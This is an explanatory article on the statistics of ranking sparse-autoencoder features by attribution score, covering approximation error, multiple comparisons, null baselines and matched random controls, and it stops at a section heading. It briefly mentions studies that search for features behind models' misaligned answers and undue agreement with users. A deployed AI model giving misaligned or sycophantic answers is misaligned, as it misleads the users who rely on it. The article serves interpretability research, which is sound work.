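# Null Baselines and Multiple Comparisons When Ranking Model Features by Attribution

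## How features are scored and ranked, and three ways a top pick can be wrong

Mechanistic interpretability studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Many studies start from something a language model does, such as refusing a request or giving false medical advice, and search inside the model for the parts responsible. A large model has too many parts to inspect one by one, so researchers score every part, sort the scores, and look closely at the top ten or the top hundred. This ranking always produces a top ten, even in a model where no part has anything to do with the behaviour.

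### Activations, features and interventions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer updates these lists, and the model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) compares them to neural activity in a brain. The activations at each token and layer form a vector. Much of the work on features concerns one such vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to.

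Single numbers in that vector seldom correspond to anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few pieces from a large dictionary, in the hope that the pieces will be easier to recognise. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the Anthropic model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries. The encoder gives entry *i* the activation

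$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where *x* is the model's activation vector, *w* and *b* are learned weights, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Each entry is a feature, and the vector $d_i$ is its feature direction. Training penalises poor reconstruction and large feature activations, so almost every feature is zero on any given token. On average, fewer than 300 were active. One feature in the largest dictionary fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% may lie outside any analysis of features. About 65% of the 34 million features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

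The texts on which a feature fires suggest what it represents, but researchers have to intervene on the feature to find out what it does to the output. Ablation sets a feature to zero, or to its average value (mean ablation), and measures the change in the output. Patching gives the feature the value it had on another prompt. Steering adds a multiple of the feature direction while the model runs, written $h \leftarrow h + \alpha d_i$ in *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), where α sets the strength. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. This shows that the direction can change the output, but it is weak evidence of how much the feature contributes on ordinary text, where its value is far lower. Researchers use the same interventions to argue for a circuit, a set of components and connections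 that together carry out a behaviour.

Features need to be ranked because there are so many of them. Even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), and many of the features concern syntax or particular words rather than anything relevant to safety. Anthropic used SAE features in the alignment assessment of its model Claude Opus 4.6, along with attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another. A wrong top pick can therefore mislead a safety assessment as well as a research paper.

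### From an exact ablation to a cheap score

An attribution score estimates the effect of ablating a feature without ablating it. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) derive a version used at OpenAI to search for features behind misaligned answers.

Take a prompt, a completion *C* that shows the behaviour, and the activation vector $a_t$ at token *t* of the prompt. The projection $a_t \cdot d_i$ measures how much of the vector lies along the direction of feature *i*. Let $\bar{a}$ be the average activation over a large and varied set of prompts. Now replace the feature's projection by its average value, leave the rest of the vector alone, and call the altered vector $\tilde{a}_{i,t}$. Run the remaining layers on each of the two vectors and compare the losses:

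$$\Delta L_{i,t} = L(\tilde{a}_{i,t}) - L(a_t).$$

The loss *L* is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to *C*. A positive difference means *C* became less likely, so the feature had been helping to produce it. Using the projection in place of the encoder's output $f_i$ is a simplification that can give a score to a feature the encoder leaves at zero, because the activation vector nearly always has some component along every direction.

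Computing the exact difference requires a separate model run for each feature on each prompt. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use a dictionary of two million features, so 35 prompts would require 70 million runs. Treating each token position separately would require many more.

The gradient offers a way round this. Written $g_t$, it lists how fast the loss changes as each number in $a_t$ changes, and one backward pass through the network (the same calculation that training uses) yields it for all tokens at once. Along the direction $d_i$ the slope of the loss is $g_t \cdot d_i$. If $d_i$ has length one, mean ablation moves the activation along that direction by $-(a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i$. Slope times distance gives the first-order approximation:

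$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big) \approx \Delta L_{i,t}.$$

The score is large when increasing the feature would make *C* more likely and the feature is well above its average. It is also positive when increasing the feature would make *C* less likely and the feature is below its average.

Other versions differ in the reference value and in the output they track. Templeton and colleagues use zero as the reference value and track the difference between the scores of two candidate next tokens. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda named, takes the reference value from a second prompt. According to *AtP* (2024), it needs two forward passes and one backward pass to score every component on a pair of prompts. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies the method to the connections in a network with the same number of passes.

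In an invented example, a model gives *C* the probability 0.7, and three features, P, Q and R, feed into the log-odds *z* of *C* against all other continuations, where $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. One unit of P raises *z* by 1, one unit of Q by 3, and one unit of R by 1/30. At p = 0.7, the loss falls at a rate of 0.3 per unit of *z*.

| Feature | Slope of the loss along the direction | Distance above average | Attribution score | Exact change in loss |
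|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −0.30 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 1.07 |
| Q | −0.90 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| R | −0.01 | 8.0 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Ranking by slope would put Q first, and ranking by activation would put R first. Attribution ranks P first, as does exact ablation. Increasing Q's activation would strongly affect the model's output, but Q is barely active on this prompt. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also distinguish features that *could* cause a completion from features that did.

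The score underestimates the size of P's effect. Ablating P lowers the probability of *C* from 0.70 to 0.24, and the score is little more than half of the resulting rise in loss, because the slope gets steeper as the probability falls. The error can be much larger. Suppose the model starts at a probability of 0.999, and a feature with the same influence per unit as P is eight units above its average. The loss is nearly flat at that starting point, so the score is only 0.008, yet ablating the feature would lower the probability to 0.25 and raise the loss by 1.38. Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn about this plateau and mention integrated gradients as one remedy, which averages the slope at several points between the actual value and the reference value.

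Real networks also show errors of this kind. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution with exact patching on fourteen combinations of model and task, mostly for whole attention heads. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ran from 7% to 69% of the full range of true effects. One head in the small model GPT-2 ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution, which underestimated its effect more than fourfold. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the curvature of the network downstream of the component, which a straight-line estimate ignores.

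In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested the same first-order approximation against the effects of steering SAE features. The estimate was close for small steps. It still had the right sign for nearly all features when the step matched the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that size, it was off by more than half for most features.

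Ablating each shortlisted feature to measure its exact effect is a partial remedy that takes little compute. A hundred features require a hundred runs per prompt, and any feature that ranked highly only because of approximation error will drop out. This can't recover features that the approximation wrongly left off the shortlist.

### Averaging over prompts and pairing completions

A feature's score on one token of one prompt depends heavily on the wording. Because the same dictionary applies to every token and prompt, researchers can average the score over all tokens of a prompt and then over many prompts. If the prompts are independent, the random variation in this average shrinks with the square root of their number, so 35 prompts cut it to about a sixth. But averaging can hide a feature that matters on only a few tokens. A feature that scores 0.60 on one decisive token and zero on the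 other 99 averages 0.006.

Averaging over prompts doesn't remove the errors of the approximation either. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that attribution's error for a given component is similar from prompt to prompt. In their GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Corrections learned from a few exactly measured prompts cut the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% on a factual-recall task, which would not have been possible if the errors were pure noise. The components were attention heads, and SAE features may behave differently, but the mathematics of the approximation is the same for both.

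A high average can still mean only that a feature helps the model write anything at all on the topic. To narrow the score down, Dupre la Tour and Mossing sample a second completion *C′* from the same prompt, one without the behaviour, and subtract its score. The prompt is identical, so the activations on it are identical too, and only the gradients differ:

$$\delta_{i,t}(C) - \delta_{i,t}(C') = -\big((g_t^{C} - g_t^{C'}) \cdot d_i\big)\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big).$$

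The difference between the two scores estimates how much the feature favoured *C* over *C′*. In the invented example, suppose P scores 0.60 for *C* and 0.58 for *C′*, while Q scores 0.09 and −0.15. The differences are 0.02 for P and 0.24 for Q, so Q now ranks above P. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average this difference over many pairs and rank the features by it. They also recommend using completions sampled from the model itself, since the aim is to explain what the model does rather than what someone else wrote.

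Pairing cancels whatever the two completions share, but anything that regularly differs between the two groups stays in the score, whether or not it is the behaviour in question.

### Scores that use activations alone

Many studies rank features without any gradient. One common score is the class-mean difference, which *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) uses to choose features for steering:

$$\Delta_i = \text{mean of } f_i \text{ over texts with the behaviour} - \text{mean of } f_i \text{ over neutral texts}.$$

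Another score is the correlation between a feature's activation and an outcome, such as whether the model answered correctly. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) ranks features this way because it needs no backward pass and scales easily to a hundred thousand features or more. The paper uses the correlation as a first filter, and one variant of its method keeps only the features whose steering improves results.

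Neither formula includes the feature's effect on the output. Guo and colleagues give an example in which two coordinates always take the same value in ordinary text, but the output depends only on the second. The first correlates perfectly with the output, yet changing it does nothing. No amount of ordinary text can show which coordinate affects the output, but intervening on one of them alone can.

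A case from Gemma-2-9B, which Guo and colleagues picked after the fact as an illustration, looks similar. The model continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. An activation-based method selected 39 features for the task. Setting its top-ranked feature to zero hardly changed the probability. Setting its 23rd-ranked feature to zero raised the probability to 0.403, though this altered the activations only a quarter as much. One backward pass predicted both results closely. Across four models, they found a large gap between association and intervention.

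Templeton and colleagues also saw a difference when they asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten most active features. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, a plausible step in the reasoning, was only the 70th most active. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it suggests why researchers looking for causes would start from attribution.

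### Null hypotheses, p-values and null baselines

An attribution score is deterministic for a fixed model, prompt and completion. Randomness comes from the choice of prompts and the sampling of completions, so another 35 prompts on the same theme would give every feature a somewhat different average.

A null hypothesis is a statement that a particular relation is absent. For a single feature, it might be that the paired score averages zero over all the prompts the researchers could have drawn. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the analysis were correct. Suppose a researcher chooses one feature in advance and finds a positive paired score on all ten of ten prompts. If positive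 and negative scores were equally likely and the prompts independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024, a p-value of about 0.001. This does not mean the feature has a 99.9% chance of mattering, because the p-value is calculated by assuming the null hypothesis is true and so cannot be the probability that it is true.

One of the "other assumptions" is that nobody picked the result because it looked strong. Feature rankings violate this assumption by design. Greenland and colleagues note that a p-value may be small only because someone selected it for being small. The American Statistical Association makes the same point in *The ASA Statement on p values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016). If researchers run many analyses and report the ones that pass a threshold, the reported p-values become "essentially uninterpretable". Readers need to know how many hypotheses the researchers explored,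 which is two million for a feature at the top of a list of two million.

The null hypothesis of exactly zero is also weak here because almost any direction in a densely connected network has some influence on the output. Wasserstein and Lazar note that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough. With enough prompts, a researcher could therefore declare most of the dictionary significant and learn very little.

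A null baseline avoids part of this problem. It is the set of scores or effects that the same procedure yields when the claimed relation is absent by construction. In the best-known example, from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis without correcting for the number of brain locations tested. The analysis reported locations that predicted the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls for similar controls with language models, such as running the whole analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. These controls are easy to build for a neural network, and much easier than for a brain. A fair test compares the top-ranked feature with the baseline's top-ranked feature, because both were selected by the same search.

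### Three errors

A feature can have no effect on the behaviour and still rank high by chance. Its average score on the sample is its true average plus an error that depends on which prompts were sampled, and sorting by score brings large positive errors to the top along with large true effects. The score alone can't distinguish the two. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classifies this problem, along with missing corrections for multiple comparisons, as estimation error, which it treats as something standard statistical practice can handle.

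A feature can also have a real effect that is not the claimed behaviour. When Templeton and colleagues used other comparison tokens, their prompt about state capitals brought up features for trivia questions and geographical locations in general. They suspect that these features guide the model towards naming a city rather than phrasing the answer some other way. Ablating one might well lower the probability of "Sacramento" every time, but the label "knows state capitals" would still be wrong. The same mistake can happen with paired completions. If the deceptive answers in a dataset are also longer or more emotional than the honest ones, a feature for length or emotion will get a high paired score. A tiny p-value doesn't rule out this mistake, because it is evidence that the two groups differ, not that the researcher has labelled the difference correctly.

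The last error is to overstate the size of a real effect on the right behaviour. Suppose two features each have a true effect of 0.10, and each measurement is either 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low with equal probability. A researcher who keeps the higher of the two will record 0.15 three times out of four, and 0.125 on average. This is the winner's curse, and it grows with the number of candidates and the noise in each measurement. The same problem arose in brain imaging, where, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, analyses that were not independent produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour. In language model research, the likely result is that a paper presents a feature as *the* driver of a behaviour when it is one modest contributor among many.

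On fresh prompts, the score of a feature that ranked high by chance tends to fall back to about zero, and an overstated effect shrinks to roughly its true size. But the feature for longer answers will score as well as before if the new deceptive answers are longer too, so rescoring would not catch that error.

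## How many top picks chance alone produces

### The dead salmon

The dead-salmon scan is a numerical example of what happens when researchers run thousands of tests and keep whatever passes. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) described it on a poster, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. The scanner recorded 140 images of the fish, each divided into small blocks called voxels. For each of 8,064 voxels, the researchers tested whether the signal was higher while a photograph was on the screen than during rest periods. They counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a group of at least three.

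Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. A longer journal version by Bennett, Baird and colleagues reports a second, smaller group in the spinal column.

When there is no real effect, about one test in a thousand passes a threshold of 0.001, which is about eight voxels here. Sixteen passed, twice the expected number, but neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, partly because the software blurs the image before testing. False positives therefore occur in clusters, and their number varies a lot. The analysis also ignored correlations in scanner noise between successive images, and ignoring them tends to make p-values too small.

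Bennett and colleagues then repeated the test with two corrections for the number of voxels. One limits the expected share of active voxels that are false positives, and the other limits the chance of getting any false positives at all. No active voxels remained under either correction, even when they relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%.

Every major software package for brain imaging already included corrections for multiple comparisons, but Bennett and colleagues found that only 193 of 260 relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used one. At a conference poster session, only 9 of 42 presenters had. Many of the others relied on a stricter threshold and a minimum cluster size, which doesn't solve the problem because the same cutoff can't suit both 15,000 voxels and 45,000. Bennett and colleagues cite a simulation in which a threshold of 0.005 and a minimum of ten voxels produced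 "active" clusters in pure noise almost every time. Keeping the top 100 features regardless of dictionary size has the same weakness.

The mistake is easy to repeat with a language model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* ran 300 film-review sentences through a copy of BERT, an early language model, with random weights. For every layer, it correlated each of the main directions of variation in the activations with the sentiment of the reviews. Some correlations reached p < 0.05 even though the network was untrained. The paper calls this the easy case, since a standard correction should remove such weak correlations. Hartman's interactive notebook *Dead Salmons of Interpretability*, based on the paper, lets readers adjust the threshold for thousands of noise-only tests and see how the number of "discoveries" changes.

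### The best score among useless features

If *m* features have no effect and each has a probability α of passing its test, the expected number of false positives is *mα*. For 30,000 features, this is 1,500 at the usual threshold of 0.05 and 30 at 0.001. For two million features, it is 100,000 and 2,000 at the same thresholds. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) notes that a researcher with a dictionary of about 32,000 features may find hundreds that seem to follow a text's sentiment, and that most of them may be false.

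A top-k list has no threshold, so what matters is how high the best of the useless features score. To compare features on one scale, divide each average paired score by its standard error, the typical size of its random error. If the feature has no effect, the result roughly follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, gives a simple upper bound on the expected maximum of *m* such scores:

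$$E[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_m)] \le \sqrt{2\ln m}.$$

The bound is 4.5 for 30,000 features and 5.4 for two million. It describes the growth well but is too high as an estimate, and DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, advise against using it as one unless *m* is "fantastically large". They suggest

$$E[\max] \approx \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{e^{-\gamma}}{m}\right),$$

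where $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is the score below which a share *q* of the bell curve lies and γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. For 10,000 scores this gives 3.86, against an exact value of 3.85 and a bound of 4.29.

By this formula, chance alone gives the best of 30,000 useless features a score of about 4.1 and the best of two million about 5.0. Most researchers would take a score of 4.1 as overwhelming evidence if the feature had been chosen in advance, because the p-value would be about 0.00002.

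### An invented example

Suppose a dictionary has 30,000 features and 50 of them are relevant to the behaviour. A relevant feature's paired score averages 0.5 standard deviations above zero, where the standard deviation is the spread of its scores across prompt pairs. The other 29,950 features average zero. Researchers score every feature on 35 prompt pairs and keep the ones with the highest positive scores.

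Averaging over *n* pairs divides the random error by √n. On the standardised scale, a relevant feature therefore has an expected score of 0.5 × √35 = 2.96, and a useless one has an expected score of 0. Both have a standard deviation of 1. Write *Q(t)* for the share of a standard normal distribution above *t*. The cutoff *t* for a list of *k* features then solves

$$k = 29{,}950\,Q(t) + 50\,Q(t-2.96).$$

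For *k* = 100 the solution is *t* = 2.82. About 0.24% of the 29,950 useless features (72) score higher than that, as do about 55% of the relevant features (28). Each relevant feature has a better than even chance of making the top 100, but most of the list is still useless features because they outnumber the relevant ones 599 to 1.

For *k* = 10 the cutoff rises to 3.90, and the list contains on average 1.4 noise features and 8.6 relevant ones. The top of the ranking has less noise because relevant features have a mean score of 2.96. The highest of 50 standard normal scores is 2.25 on average, so the best relevant feature reaches about 5.2, compared with 4.1 for the best noise feature. A feature at rank 10 is about twice as likely to be relevant as noise, while at rank 100 the odds are about 11 to 1 that it is noise.

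With two million features and the same 50 relevant ones, the highest-scoring irrelevant feature scores 5.0, almost as high as the best relevant one. About 92 of the top 100 features and 7 of the top 10 are then irrelevant.

The table gives the expected number of noise features for other numbers of pairs.

| Prompt pairs | Expected score of a relevant feature | Top 100 of 30,000 | Top 10 of 30,000 | Top 100 of 2 million | Top 10 of 2 million |
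|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 94 | 8.5 | 99 | 9.9 |
| 35 | 3.0 | 72 | 1.4 | 92 | 6.9 |
| 70 | 4.2 | 55 | 0.0 | 71 | 0.4 |
| 148 | 6.1 | 50 | 0.0 | 51 | 0.0 |

Doubling the pairs from 35 to 70 removes almost all noise features from the top 10, even with two million features. The top 100 always contains at least 50 noise features, because only 50 features are relevant. If the true effect were weaker, at 0.25 standard deviations, researchers would need four times as many pairs for the same result.

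Keeping only the features that beat the best score expected from noise can discard most of the relevant ones. In the example with 30,000 features, a cutoff of 4.1 would keep about 6 of the 50 relevant features, and with two million a cutoff of 5.0 would keep one. DasGupta and colleagues simulated 10,000 scores that included 60 real signals of strength 3.03. They found 6 of the 60 on average with a cutoff at √(2 ln m), and up to 14 with lower cutoffs. Corrections that allow a small share of false positives do better.

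### How close the example is to real studies

The numbers 35 and 148 come from Dupre la Tour and Mossing, who used 35 pairs of completions to look for features behind misaligned answers and 148 pairs for features behind undue agreement with a user's beliefs. Each time, they kept the top 100 features from a dictionary that typically holds two million. Nobody knows how many of those features were relevant or how strong their effects were, and the example depends heavily on both. If 500 of the 30,000 features were relevant rather than 50, only about 2 of the top 100 would be noise.

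Enkhbayar's results give a rough idea of how common relevant features can be. Of the 512 most active features of a small model, Pythia-70M, 129 passed a test for association with the sentiment of film reviews, and 10% of those 129 are expected to be false positives. The 129 are a quarter of the features tested, or 0.4% of the dictionary if none of the untested features is relevant. The share in the invented example is 0.17%. Enkhbayar concludes that the other three quarters are noise or spurious correlations, but a feature can also fail the test because its effect is too weak to detect. Sentiment is a broad property of a text, and a rare behaviour such as sabotage may well involve fewer features.

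Top lists do carry some signal. Guo and colleagues chose sets of features by attribution and by several activation-based scores, then ablated them on held-out prompts. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects. Dupre la Tour and Mossing found that steering with many of their top 100 features changed how often the model misbehaved. The same feature also ranked first in both of their searches. If both rankings were pure noise and every feature had an equal chance of ranking first, the probability of that would be one in two million. But some features have a better chance than others, even when none of them matters.

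### Why real scores can be worse

The example gives every feature the same amount of noise, but real features differ, and noisier ones tend to rise in a ranking by raw average score. Suppose the scores of a tenth of the useless features vary twice as much from pair to pair as those of the rest. About 90 of the top 100 features by raw average are then useless, up from 72, as are nearly all of the top 10, up from 1 or 2. The same noisy features would also tend to rank highest in study after study, which could look like replication.

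Dividing each average by its standard error removes this advantage, but it works badly for features that rarely fire. For example, a useless feature might fire on one prompt in a hundred, scoring +1 or −1 with equal probability when it does. Over 35 pairs, its average has a standard error of 0.017. If it fires three times and scores +1 each time, its average is 0.086, five standard errors above zero. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a score at least this high would be about one in five million. The true chance is about one in 1,600, so a dictionary with 30,000 such features would produce about 19 scores this high by chance.

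That calculation uses the feature's long-run standard error, which researchers rarely know. If they estimate it from the same 35 pairs, the three lucky firings give a score of only 1.8. But a feature that really matters on each of the three prompts where it fires also scores 1.8, so it has no chance of making the list.

Estimating the standard error from few prompts can inflate the scores of ordinary features too, because the estimate is sometimes too small by chance. With 35 pairs, the standardised score of a useless feature follows Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution, so very high scores are more common. The best of 30,000 useless features then scores about 4.7 rather than 4.1.

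Attribution also adds heavy tails, because each score is a slope multiplied by a distance, and the product is extreme when both are large. If slope and distance are independent and each follows a normal distribution centered on zero, an average of 35 such products exceeds 4.1 standard errors about three times as often as a normally distributed score would.

Statisticians met this problem in genetics, where studies compare thousands of genes in a few dozen samples. Fan, Hall and Yao showed in *To how many simultaneous hypothesis tests* that p-values from the normal or t distribution stay accurate across *N* tests if ln *N* grows more slowly than the cube root of the sample size. For 30,000 features ln *N* is 10.3, and the cube root of 35 is 3.3. The result describes growth rates, not a fixed limit, but 35 prompts look like far too few for the extreme p-values that a ranking of 30,000 features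 depends on. Bootstrapping, which estimates the noise by resampling the data, relaxes the condition to roughly the square root of the sample size, which is still only 5.9 here. According to *Cramér-type moderate deviations for Studentized two-sample U-statistics with applications* (2014), the bootstrap's guarantee also requires tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and gene data often have heavier ones.

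### Correlated features

The features in the example are independent, but those in a real dictionary can't be, because all their scores come from the same few activation vectors and gradients. A dictionary also has many more directions than the activation vector has dimensions, so many directions must overlap.

Correlation makes false positives cluster without changing their expected number. With a threshold of 0.001, 30,000 useless features still produce 30 on average. In an extreme case, the 30,000 features are 300 groups of 100 exact copies. About three times in four, no feature passes, and otherwise at least 100 pass together. The best score is then the highest of 300 separate draws instead of 30,000, or about 2.9 instead of 4.1, so requiring 4.1 is too strict. Bennett and colleagues criticise the simplest correction in brain imaging as too strict for the same reason, because it treats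 neighbouring voxels as separate evidence.

Correlation between scores can barely raise the best noise score. Nobel's bound holds whether or not the scores are independent, and even the worst-case dependence would raise the 4.1 only to about 4.2.

The greater danger is that researchers will count similar features as independent evidence. If eight of the top ten features concern fraud and have nearly the same direction, they will rise and fall together on any set of prompts, so a single chance result may have put all eight on the list.

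### Choosing k by attribution mass

Researchers also have to decide where to cut the list. One way is to keep enough features to cover most of the total attribution. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, did this in a study of demographic stereotypes in the model Gemma-2-9B. Their prompts listed eight names or professions and asked the model to assign a race, gender or level of education to each. In every layer they kept the 100 features with the largest absolute attribution scores and ablated them. To justify the number 100, they sorted each layer's features by absolute score and computed the share of the total held by the top *k*, often called the attribution mass:

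$$M(k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} |s_{(i)}|}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} |s_i|},$$

where $s_{(i)}$ is the score at rank *i*. In most layers the top 100 held 75% to 85% of the mass, and another 100 features typically added only 5% to 10%. The first layer was an exception, at about 30%. Shan and Mueller conclude that a few dozen features account for the bulk of the causal influence on the model's answers.

Noise adds to the mass too, because taking absolute values stops positive and negative errors from cancelling. Shan and Mueller use zero as the reference value, so a feature that doesn't fire scores exactly zero. The mass is therefore spread over only the active features, and an SAE usually has few of them on any one token.

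Suppose 200 features are active, none has any effect, and their scores are normal noise of equal variance. The top 100 are the half with absolute scores above 0.67 standard deviations, and they hold $e^{-0.67^2/2}$, or 80%, of the total absolute score. With 1,000 active features, the top 100 would hold 26%. These figures happen to be close to those of Shan and Mueller. Since noise alone can produce a share of 80%, such a share is no evidence against noise, though it doesn't show that their scores are noise.

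If 20 of the 200 features are relevant, with an expected score of 2.96 as in the invented example, nearly all 20 reach the top 100, which then holds 82% of the mass. The other 80 or so features in the top 100 are noise. Adding the relevant features changes the top 100's share by two percentage points.

For some of their lists, Shan and Mueller have better evidence than the mass. Ablating the features chosen on the task of matching names to races cut racial stereotyping of professions by 34% and accuracy on the names by only 2%. Some of those features must matter, but ablating them all at once can't show how many. Chance is also less of a worry on the name tasks, which had 200 prompts each. The profession tasks had only 41 each, close to the 35 of the invented example, and all reshuffled the same 41 professions. To tell whether 80% is a lot, we would need the same curve for a case in which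 no feature is relevant.

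## Comparing the top picks with random features, random dictionaries and untrained networks

Researchers can create a baseline in which no feature is relevant by replacing part of the analysis with something random. They can replace the selected features, the feature directions, the dictionary or the network, and each replacement rules out a different way that a top pick could score highly without being relevant.

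### Any feature from the same dictionary

The simplest baseline is a random feature from the same dictionary. Researchers ablate it or steer with it exactly as they did with the top pick, and compare the changes in behaviour. If random features have as much effect as the top pick, almost any disturbance of the model would have done the same.

Random features are a very weak baseline for ablation. A feature drawn at random from Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary has only about a 1 in 110,000 chance of being active on a given token, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. A top pick can therefore beat a hundred random features just by being active on the prompts. Steering avoids this problem because it adds the feature's direction whether or not the feature is active.

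The comparison also has to use a measure other than the ranking score, because the top pick has the highest score by definition. In the standardised units of the invented example, the best of 30,000 useless features would score about 4.1 and the best of 100 of them chosen at random about 2.5, a gap that comes entirely from searching more features. Effects on new prompts are a fairer basis for comparison.

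### Features matched on firing rate, size and layer

A stricter baseline uses random features that fire about as often and as strongly as the top pick. It rules out the possibility that any equally active feature would have had the same effect. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) defines a feature's firing frequency over *N* texts as

$$\mathrm{freq}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[a_f(x_i) > 10^{-6}\right],$$

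where $a_f(x_i)$ is the feature's activation on the last token of text *i*, and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The paper uses 2,048 texts, drops features that fire almost never or almost always, and draws 300 of the rest. For rare features, 2,048 texts are too few. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 would show no firings at all about four times in five.

To find matches, researchers can group the features in the same layer by firing rate and average activation when active, then draw from the top pick's group. They should measure both on the prompts under study, because a feature for cookery may fire constantly on recipes but hardly ever on general text. They should exclude near-copies of the top pick, which would share its effect. They also shouldn't match on attribution score, because that would remove the difference under test.

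In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) used matched features in an experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model. When this model is asked what fascinates it, its answers tend to be about consciousness and reality. The researchers ranked 32,000 features by how much more active each was in these answers than in recipes and repair instructions, and checked the selection with a label-shuffling test. They then chose three high-ranking features, which seemed to represent philosophy of mind, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder at the cosmos.

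They subtracted all three directions at once while the model answered six prompts, 12 times each. Half the prompts were practical tasks, such as writing a recipe for tomato soup. In 7 of the 72 completions, the model kept the usual template but filled it with invented codes such as "Vc. 100+". Subtracting only one direction at the same strength left the practical tasks intact.

To test whether removing any three active features would have the same effect, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen looked for features that were clearly active on the practical tasks but had no marked preference for introspective answers. They found 71 and formed five groups of three from them. Within each group, the directions overlapped little, as in the original trio, and their sum had almost the same length, so the same coefficient gave an equally large push. None of the 360 completions contained the invented codes. This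 is good evidence that the codes depend on which three features are removed.

The matched groups did damage the text in other ways. A detector for repeated words, repeated characters and very short answers flagged between 8.3% and 54.2% of each group's completions, compared with 4.2% for the selected trio. Judged by this measure alone, the selected features would have seemed less harmful than all five matched groups.

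### Why one draw is not enough

The range from 8.3% to 54.2% also shows the danger of relying on a single random draw. All five groups satisfied the same matching rules, so a researcher who tested only one could have gotten either figure.

Rajabinasab, Houle and colleagues (2027), in *Worse than Random*, measured this spread in a more traditional part of machine learning, where the features are columns of a dataset, such as the activity of a gene or the brightness of a pixel. On 23 datasets, they compared eight methods for choosing informative columns without labels against 100 random selections per dataset. When they kept at most 10% of the columns, the best and worst random selections differed by up to about 0.2 on performance measures that run from 0 to 1. Comparing a method with just one random selection could therefore make a useless method look good or a good one look useless, depending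 on the draw.

None of the eight methods was significantly better than the average random selection, but that result probably doesn't carry over to rankings of SAE features. Random selection did well because the columns were highly redundant, so almost any subset held enough information. The invented example of 50 relevant features among 30,000 looks more like *madelon*, an artificial dataset with a few relevant columns among many noise columns. Random selection performed worst there, had one of its largest spreads, and clearly lost to two simple methods.

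Rajabinasab and colleagues recommend reporting the mean μ and standard deviation σ over many random draws, together with the Z-score of the method under test:

$$Z = \frac{T - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where *T* is the method's performance or, for an SAE feature, the size of its effect. A Z-score is easy to interpret if the random effects follow a bell curve. The effects of random features often won't, because many are close to zero and a few are large.

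Counting avoids this assumption. With *B* random draws, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* computes the p-value as

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of draws with an effect of at least } T}{B + 1}.$$

Adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen threshold for any number of draws. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1), which is 0.0099 for 100 draws and 0.048 for 20. With one draw it is 0.5, so comparing the top pick with a single random feature can never give a significant result, however small that feature's effect. The calculation assumes that a useless top pick would behave like one of the random draws, which again requires testing on prompts that were not used to choose it.

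### Random directions of equal length

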